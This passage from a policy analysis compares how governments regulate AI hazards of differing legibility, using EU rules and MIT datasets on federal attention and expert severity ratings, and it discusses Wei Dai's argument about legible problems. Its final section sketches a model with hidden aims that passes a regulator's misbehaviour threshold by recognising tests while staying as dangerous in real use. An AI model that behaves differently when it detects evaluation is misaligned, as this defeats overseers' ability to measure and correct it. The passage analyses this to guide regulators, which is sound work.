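| Wrong automated decision on benefits | December 2016 | EU high-risk duties, December 2027 | 11 years, if the EU keeps to its new date |
| AI-enabled cyberattack | November 2025 | EU frontier duties, August 2025 | Rule came 3 months earlier |
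| Unauthorised actions by an AI agent | July 2026 | EU frontier duties, August 2025 | Rule came 11 months earlier |
| AI-assisted biological weapons | None | EU frontier duties, August 2025 | Rule came first |
| Deployed model with hidden aims | None known | EU frontier duties, August 2025 | Rule came first |
| Job loss among young workers | August 2025 | None | Still open |
| Racing between developers | No agreed date | None | Still open |
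| Gradual disempowerment | No agreed date | None | Still open |

The starting dates are debatable, and the choice affects how fast the EU appears to have acted. Its ban on undressing tools came roughly nine years after the first reports of sexual deepfakes, but only 11 months after the Grok scandal. Governments can leave a long-known harm unaddressed for years until one conspicuous episode puts it on the agenda, as Birkland's theory of focusing events would predict.

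The rows for existing harms and feared harms are also hard to compare, because a hazard that has not yet hurt anyone can't have a long interval, however slow the legislature is. The AI Act supplies the rule in six of the rows, and in four of those it is the same set of duties, so they are closer to one decision than to four.

### Do the ratings predict the record?

If governments dealt with legible hazards first, the hazards with rules should have higher legibility ratings than those without. Six of the ten rated hazards had a binding rule in force by December 2026, and their average legibility, using the mean of the four properties, is 2.88. The other four (wrong benefit decisions, racing, job loss and gradual disempowerment) average 2.44. The difference is in the expected direction but small. Four hazards picked at random from the ten would have an average at least this low in 53 of the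 210 possible selections, or about 25% of the time.

The minimum score is no better a predictor of which risks have a rule. Biological weapons, hidden aims and gradual disempowerment all have a minimum of 1, but only two of the three have a rule.

The source of a risk better predicts whether a rule covers it. All three structural hazards are among the four without a rule, which would happen only about 3% of the time if those four were distributed at random. That figure overstates the evidence, because one EU law accounts for five of the six hazards that have a rule, and the pattern became apparent only after the table was filled in. The pattern is still surprising, because the source of a risk did not help explain its legibility.

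One explanation is that a rule needs someone to obey it. Having someone to regulate is different from attributability. Investigators might never prove that a biological attack would have failed without a chatbot's help, but legislators know in advance which companies train the most capable models and can tell them to take precautions. For the decline in junior hiring, legislators would have to decide whether to regulate the developers of AI, the ten thousand employers who use it or nobody. The explanation fits racing less well, since there are only a few leading developers and a legislature could set the same testing requirements for all of them. The obstacle there is probably that the most important competitors are in different countries and each government wants its own companies to win.

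Governments have acted on risks they can't see well, but so far they seem to have demanded less than they do for more legible risks. A carmaker must report a serious crash within five days, and a platform has 48 hours to remove an intimate image. Officials can easily check whether either deadline was met. For biological weapons and hidden aims, developers mostly have to write a plan and follow it, and an outsider would struggle to say whether the plan is good enough. Agent intrusions fall in between, because SB 53 sets a deadline for reporting incidents but defines them so narrowly that many intrusions may not count.

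## Which severe risks get little attention

A list of rules shows which risks governments have acted on, but not whether they overlooked a worse one. A risk is structurally neglected if experts judge it severe, it gets little attention, and its own features keep attention low. This excludes mild risks, which officials can reasonably ignore, and severe risks that they may ignore for a while only because the risks are new. Structural neglect is harder to correct because the features that cause it don't go away with time.

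Two datasets from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) cover the first two parts of this definition. One counts how often US federal documents discuss each of 24 AI risks, and the other records experts' views on how severe the same risks are.

### Attention in 684 documents

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines 684 federal documents from AGORA, an archive of laws and policies that directly address AI. Each document's last major activity was between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The documents include laws, executive orders, agency guidance and bills that never passed.

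A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored every document on every risk. A score of 1 means the document doesn't mention the risk, 2 means it mentions the risk briefly without specific measures, and 3 means it sets out measures in detail, typically in at least a paragraph. The document has to address the risk itself. A bill that creates an AI oversight board, for example, covers the risk of "governance failure" only if it explains how such a board could fail.

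Coverage has two parts: breadth, the share of all documents that mention a risk, and depth, the share of those documents that set out detailed measures for it. "Competitive dynamics", MIT's name for racing between developers or states, appears in 251 of the 684 documents, a breadth of 37%. Only 41 of the 251 set out detailed measures, a depth of 16%. Depth is low for almost every risk, and none reaches 50%.

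### Severity according to 272 experts

The second dataset comes from MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers.

Experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030 if nobody took new measures. Level 3 can mean up to 99 deaths and level 4 up to a million. Level 5, "catastrophic", means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or something comparably grave, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

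MIT's *Delphi findings* summarises these answers as a weighted mean. Suppose an expert gives 10 points to level 1, 10 to level 2, 30 to level 3, 30 to level 4 and 20 to level 5. Her mean severity is

0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.4.

A colleague who gave 60 points to level 3 and 40 to level 4 would also get a mean of 3.4, even though he thinks a catastrophe is impossible. The chance of catastrophe is therefore worth reading alongside the mean.

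### Equal severity, unequal attention

The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity. "Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception or weapon design that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Power centralisation" means that a few owners of powerful AI gain most of the wealth and control.

| Risk | Mean severity (of 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Documents that mention it | Documents that treat it in detail |
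|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 251 | 41 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% | 112 | 48 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 21 | 1 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 91 | 25 |

Among these five risks, mean severity varies by only 0.05 points, while mentions vary twelvefold. The chance of catastrophe varies more, but power centralisation, which has by far the fewest mentions, is in the middle of that range. Differences in severity therefore can't explain why some of these risks get far more attention than others.

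Twice as many documents mention competitive dynamics as mention dangerous capabilities, but the last column shows that almost the same number cover each in detail. Few documents mention power centralisation, and only one of the 684 covers it in detail.

The other 19 risks have mean severities of 3.44 or less, but some get far more attention. "Lack of capability or robustness", which covers most accidents, appears in 261 documents, and fraud appears in 160. AI pursuing its own goals appears in only 38, although experts gave it about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, roughly the same as they gave competitive dynamics.

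Two other risks get even less attention. "Devaluation of human effort", in which AI makes people's skills and creative work worth less, appears in 16 documents, but none discusses it in detail. "Multi-agent risks", which arise when AI systems interact, appear in nine. The Hugging Face attack, in which many agents worked together, came six months after the last of these documents.

Power centralisation is the strongest candidate for structural neglect. Other candidates are AI pursuing its own goals, environmental harm (38 mentions, two in detail), and a category that combines inequality with unemployment and worse jobs (36 mentions, seven in detail). Experts gave each of the last two more than a 10% chance of catastrophe even if companies and governments took cost-effective measures. Devaluation and multi-agent risks are weaker candidates because neither is among the five risks that experts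 rated most severe.

### How far to trust the experts

People who specialise in a risk may worry about it more than others do. Forecasters in tournaments have given much lower probabilities of AI catastrophe by 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%, although they used a stricter definition that required hundreds of millions of deaths. Different people rated each risk, so the ranking could also be distorted if some specialists exaggerated more than others. Only 34 of the 272 claimed expertise in environmental harm.

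Another survey question partly avoids this problem because all the experts, whatever their speciality, could choose up to three risks that concerned them most. Power centralisation came second with 23.5%, after cyberattacks and weapons with 26.8%. Its high severity rating is therefore not just the opinion of people who study it.

The survey did not ask which remedies would work. A government might reasonably write fewer documents about a severe risk if it did not know how to reduce it. Experts thought cost-effective measures would cut the chance of catastrophe from about 17% to 7% for competitive dynamics, but only from 18% to 11% for power centralisation. That difference might explain some of the twelvefold gap in attention, but hardly all of it.

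### Does racing refute the legibility account?

Competitive dynamics is the fourth most mentioned of the 24 risks, even though it is structural and nobody can trace a particular disaster to it. It looks like an exception to the idea that governments pay most attention to legible risks.

The four properties of legibility may matter at different stages. Legislators can mention a race that everyone can see, but to regulate it they have to decide who must do what. Racing scored 4 for visibility but only 2 for attributability and 2 for measurability, so one might expect many mentions with little detail. Racing does have the lowest depth of the 16 risks that appear in more than 40 documents.

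The next table matches the ten rated hazards to MIT's categories to test this idea more widely. Where two hazards share a category, it gives their average score. Gradual disempowerment fits "loss of human agency" best, although parts of it belong under devaluation and power centralisation.

| MIT category | Rated hazards | Visibility | Attributability | Mentions | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
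| Competitive dynamics | Racing | 4 | 2 | 251 | 16% |
| Fraud | Deepfake fraud | 4 | 3 | 160 | 39% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Driverless-car crash, wrong benefit decision | 3.5 | 3.5 | 261 | 27% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | AI-enabled cyberattack, biological weapons | 3.5 | 2 | 112 | 43% |
| Inequality and job quality | Job loss | 3 | 2 | 36 | 19% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Unauthorised agent actions, hidden aims | 2.5 | 3 | 38 | 26% |
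| Loss of human agency | Gradual disempowerment | 2 | 1 | 64 | 25% |

Visibility predicts the number of mentions fairly well. The four categories that score 3.5 or more for visibility each have at least 112 mentions, and the other three have at most 64. Attributability is a poor predictor of how much detail a category gets, because the most detailed category, cyberattacks and weapons, scores 2. That category and the second most detailed, fraud, both cover conduct that was largely illegal before AI. This supports the theory that legislators write detailed rules where they already have a legal template.

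MIT offers similar explanations for the pattern across its collection of about 1,000 documents. Attention may depend on how long people have discussed a topic, whether technical or legal frameworks exist for it, and how directly it fits established regulatory concepts. These factors are not quite legibility, though a risk that people can measure and trace is easier to fit into a law.

The pattern for visibility depends heavily on racing's score of 4. A strict rater might lower that score to 2, which would tie racing for the lowest visibility in the table even though it has the second-most mentions.

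The count of 251 mentions may also be too high. MIT's definition concerns races that lead developers to release unsafe systems, whereas federal documents often describe AI as a race that America has to win. Under the instructions, such a document counts only if it treats the race as a danger, but a language model could easily miss the distinction. Competitive dynamics is not among the five most covered risks in MIT's larger collection, which adds documents from outside the federal government. That would make sense if many of the federal mentions were about foreign rivals.

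Racing therefore does not refute the legibility account, but environmental harm and power centralisation are harder for it to explain. Electricity meters can measure much of the environmental harm from data centres, and each data centre has an address and an owner. Power centralisation is also partly visible, since anyone can look up the leading AI companies and what they are worth. If legibility decided what governments discuss, both risks should get more attention than they do.

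Poor legibility could reasonably explain the neglect of power centralisation, because people can see wealth and control becoming concentrated without seeing the harm. A voter may know what a company is worth but not which public decisions it influenced. This explanation does not work for electricity. Hung and colleagues suggest that most socioeconomic risks raise questions about who should gain and who should lose, which makes agreement difficult. The companies that gain from concentration also have money to spend on lobbying, so the theory about organised interests probably explains this neglect better than legibility does.

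### What the counts could get wrong

The document counts for fraud and for cyberattacks and weapons may be swapped. In an appendix to Hung and colleagues' paper, the entry named "fraud" has the definition of cyberattacks and weapons, and the entry named "cyberattacks" has the definition of fraud. In the expert survey, these two risks are numbered in the opposite order, so the names, rather than the definitions, may have been swapped. If so, 160 documents mention cyberattacks and weapons, and 112 mention fraud.

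Hung and colleagues also report that only 20% of the documents in the "fraud" entry mention finance and insurance. That would be odd for fraud but not for weapons, which is another sign that the entry may be mislabeled. The twelvefold range among the most severe risks and the pattern for visibility hold whether the entry covers fraud or weapons, but these counts are not reliable evidence that federal documents discuss fraud more than weapons.

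The language model's mistakes matter more for risks that few documents mention. MIT warns that the model tends to find too much coverage in documents that contain governance language. If it wrongly found a risk in 2% of the 684 documents, those errors would account for about 14 mentions, a small part of the 251 for competitive dynamics but two-thirds of the 21 for power centralisation. Such errors make neglected risks look less neglected than they are. The model could also miss genuine mentions. Before the full analysis, the researchers had compared models with human reviewers on only six documents.

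AGORA also leaves out most general laws, even if they apply to AI. This probably matters most for finance. The median expert called finance "extremely vulnerable" to 17 of the 24 risks, yet fewer than 30% of the documents on any broad group of risks mention it. Banks already have to follow many general regulations, so they may be better protected than these figures suggest. Environmental law could likewise cover some of the harm from data centres. But a risk covered by existing law can still appear in many AI documents. Fraud was a crime long before AI, and it appears in at least 112 of them.

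The counts also give a failed bill the same weight as a major executive order, so a risk mentioned 20 times in failed bills would look better covered than one addressed by a single strong law.

The cutoff of 20 January 2026 is probably the most important limitation for misalignment. The summer's intrusions, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act all came later, so a new count would almost certainly find more than 38 mentions of AI pursuing its own goals. The experts also gave their ratings before those intrusions, so both datasets at least describe roughly the same period.

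The data show neglect, but not yet that it is structural. A recount would help test the third part of the definition, whether the neglect persists. If visibility drives attention, mentions of misaligned and interacting agents should rise sharply after the summer of 2026, while mentions of power centralisation and devaluation, which had no comparable event, should stay rare. If all four rise together, newness would be a better explanation. A recount could give a result fairly soon because AGORA includes bills that have not yet passed, whereas some of the enacted documents took over a year to become law, and one took 664 days.

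### Is exposing a problem better than solving one?

Researchers also have to choose between working on legible problems and neglected ones. Wei Dai, who applied the word "legible" to AI safety, argues that making an obscure problem legible can be worth more than solving one that leaders already understand.

Dai predicts that leaders will wait to deploy AI until researchers solve the problems that leaders understand. If so, solving one of those problems removes a reason to wait. Deployment then comes sooner, and researchers have less time for the problems that leaders have not noticed. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for reducing existential risk.

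Suppose researchers solve a legible problem in year 5 and an illegible one in year 8. Leaders deploy the system in year 5, when they think it is safe, and people use it for three years with the illegible problem unsolved.

| What changes | Legible problem solved | Illegible problem solved | System deployed | Years of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 5 | Year 8 | Year 5 | 3 |
| Researchers solve the legible problem two years sooner | Year 3 | Year 8 | Year 3 | 5 |
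| Researchers solve the illegible problem two years sooner | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 5 | 1 |
| Someone makes the illegible problem legible | Year 5 | Year 8 | Year 8 | 0 |

Exposing the problem gives the best result in this example, although nobody solves any problem faster. Dai adds that developers may never use the solution to a problem they don't understand, so the third row is probably too optimistic.

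The last row holds only if leaders wait, which some commenters doubted. If they would deploy in year 5 regardless, exposing the illegible problem would not by itself protect anyone. Solving the legible problem two years sooner would then do no harm, and might give developers time to check the solution.

Dai also paraphrases a counterargument from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that working on some legible problems can help researchers solve less legible ones. For instance, training today's models on human feedback might give researchers the knowledge and skills to align much more capable systems later.

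In the example, solving the legible problem two years sooner helps only if the same work brings the other solution forward by more than two years. If the work brought that solution forward by three years, deployment would come in year 3 and the other solution in year 5, so exposure would fall from three years to two. Dai would question how strong such connections are, and whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on. One commenter thought training on human feedback had made the illegible problems worse. It could do so if, for example, a model learned to give answers people like instead of true ones.

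Another commenter thought one could use this argument against almost any good work, because it resembles saying that nobody should make an obvious improvement in case other people respond badly to it. The commenter's standard reply was that "good things are good". Dai answered that people who build more capable AI could use the same defence, since their work too does harm only if someone deploys the system before it is safe or fails to secure it.

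Dai's answer shows that indirect effects can't be ignored, but not that they usually outweigh direct ones. The charge is strongest for harms that already have victims. A bank that stops deepfake fraud protects its customers now and does little to bring a dangerous system closer. Regulating a legible risk also differs from solving it, because a binding rule can give developers a new reason to wait. Dai's argument is about researchers who work on existential risk, and it shouldn't be used against ordinary consumer protection.

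One reader said the argument had made him care slightly less about AI-related chemical, biological and nuclear threats. These threats may be legible in Dai's sense, because leaders know about them. But biological weapons scored 1 for measurability, and a leader who knows about a danger without knowing its size could easily think that developers had solved it.

Another objection is that some problems may be illegible because they are not serious. If many people have tried and failed to explain how a problem could lead to catastrophe, perhaps it couldn't. The commenter who suggested this wanted researchers to record how long they had spent trying, to help distinguish weak problems from unexamined ones. The history of asbestos is a reason for patience, since a factory inspector reported the harm more than 30 years before researchers measured it convincingly.

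Dai's practical advice is sound even if leaders are less cautious than he assumes. Governments and developers are more likely to act on a problem they can understand, and explaining it doesn't commit anyone to a particular remedy. He also wants leaders to recognise that they probably can't yet see some important problems, so that they don't take having worked through the known ones as proof of safety.

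### Ways to make a risk legible

Indicators can improve measurability. Competition authorities already use one for market concentration: they square each company's percentage share and add the results. Five AI developers with 20% each would score

5 × 20² = 2,000,

while one developer with 60% and four with 10% each would score 4,000. A government could track this every year. But if all five equal developers rented their computers from the same supplier, the score would still be 2,000, although that supplier could shut down any of them. The indicators proposed for gradual disempowerment can mislead in similar ways, so a government should use several together.

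Mandatory reporting makes harms more visible, but only those a company knows about. In the Medicare case, a duty to tell the victim within 72 hours would have let the victim learn of the intrusion 26 days sooner, but it would not have helped OpenAI notice it any earlier.

A reporting duty can even discourage companies from looking for incidents, because a company that never reviews its records has nothing to report. Regulators could also require a search. Suppose a developer reviews a random sample of 100 million of its one billion agent runs and finds four intrusions. The best estimate for all the runs is 40, with a 95% range of about 11 to 102. That estimate is imprecise, but unlike a list of known intrusions, it would let outsiders compare companies that searched equally well and counted incidents in the same way.

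Incident reporting would reveal little about job loss or power centralisation, because neither has a single event to report. Tracking them requires regular surveys and access to company data, as the payroll study of young workers shows.

The third remedy is to assign responsibility in advance. In the MIT survey, experts thought that developers of general-purpose AI and the bodies that govern AI had the most responsibility for nearly every risk, while users and the public were the most vulnerable. MIT compares this with aviation, where passengers bear much of the danger but manufacturers and regulators have to prevent it. Standards, enforcement and liability give those responsible a reason to protect everyone else.

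AI policy often leaves such duties vague. Hung and colleagues describe documents that call for departments to coordinate on security without saying what each must do, and others that ask for a plan but give no criteria for judging it. An official who fails to act can then assume that the task belonged to someone else.

Nobody can name the person who causes a structural harm such as gradual disempowerment, but a legislature could still make someone responsible for monitoring it. A law could require one agency to publish indicators of disempowerment every year and explain any change. The agency would then be accountable for failing to notice the harm, which is a more modest and achievable aim than holding someone accountable for causing it.

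### When the measure becomes the target

All three remedies can go wrong if people try to improve the measure instead of reducing the harm. For example, Congress could raise the coverage score for power centralisation by adding a detailed paragraph on it to every AI bill, even if no company behaved differently. Hung and colleagues warn that extensive coverage does not guarantee effective governance, and that overly specific standards may promote the wrong remedy.

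The danger is greatest when a model hides its aims. Suppose a regulator requires that models misbehave in no more than 0.1% of tests. The model in the earlier example misbehaved in 1% of the situations it took to be real and in 0.79% of tests, so it would fail. Its developer could make it pass by reducing the real rate to about 0.13%. The model would also pass if its real rate stayed at 1% and it learned to recognise 90% of tests. The regulator would see the same improvement in both cases, but in the second case the model would be as dangerous as before.

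A regulator can reduce this problem by using indicators to decide when to investigate, without treating a good result as proof of safety. NHTSA already uses crash reports in roughly this way. Developers would still learn which results attract investigators, so the regulator would have to change some tests without notice. Those changes would make slow harms harder to track, because a ten-year trend is visible only if someone has measured the same thing throughout. Statisticians could keep a few indicators fixed, provided that no company gains or loses anything by them.
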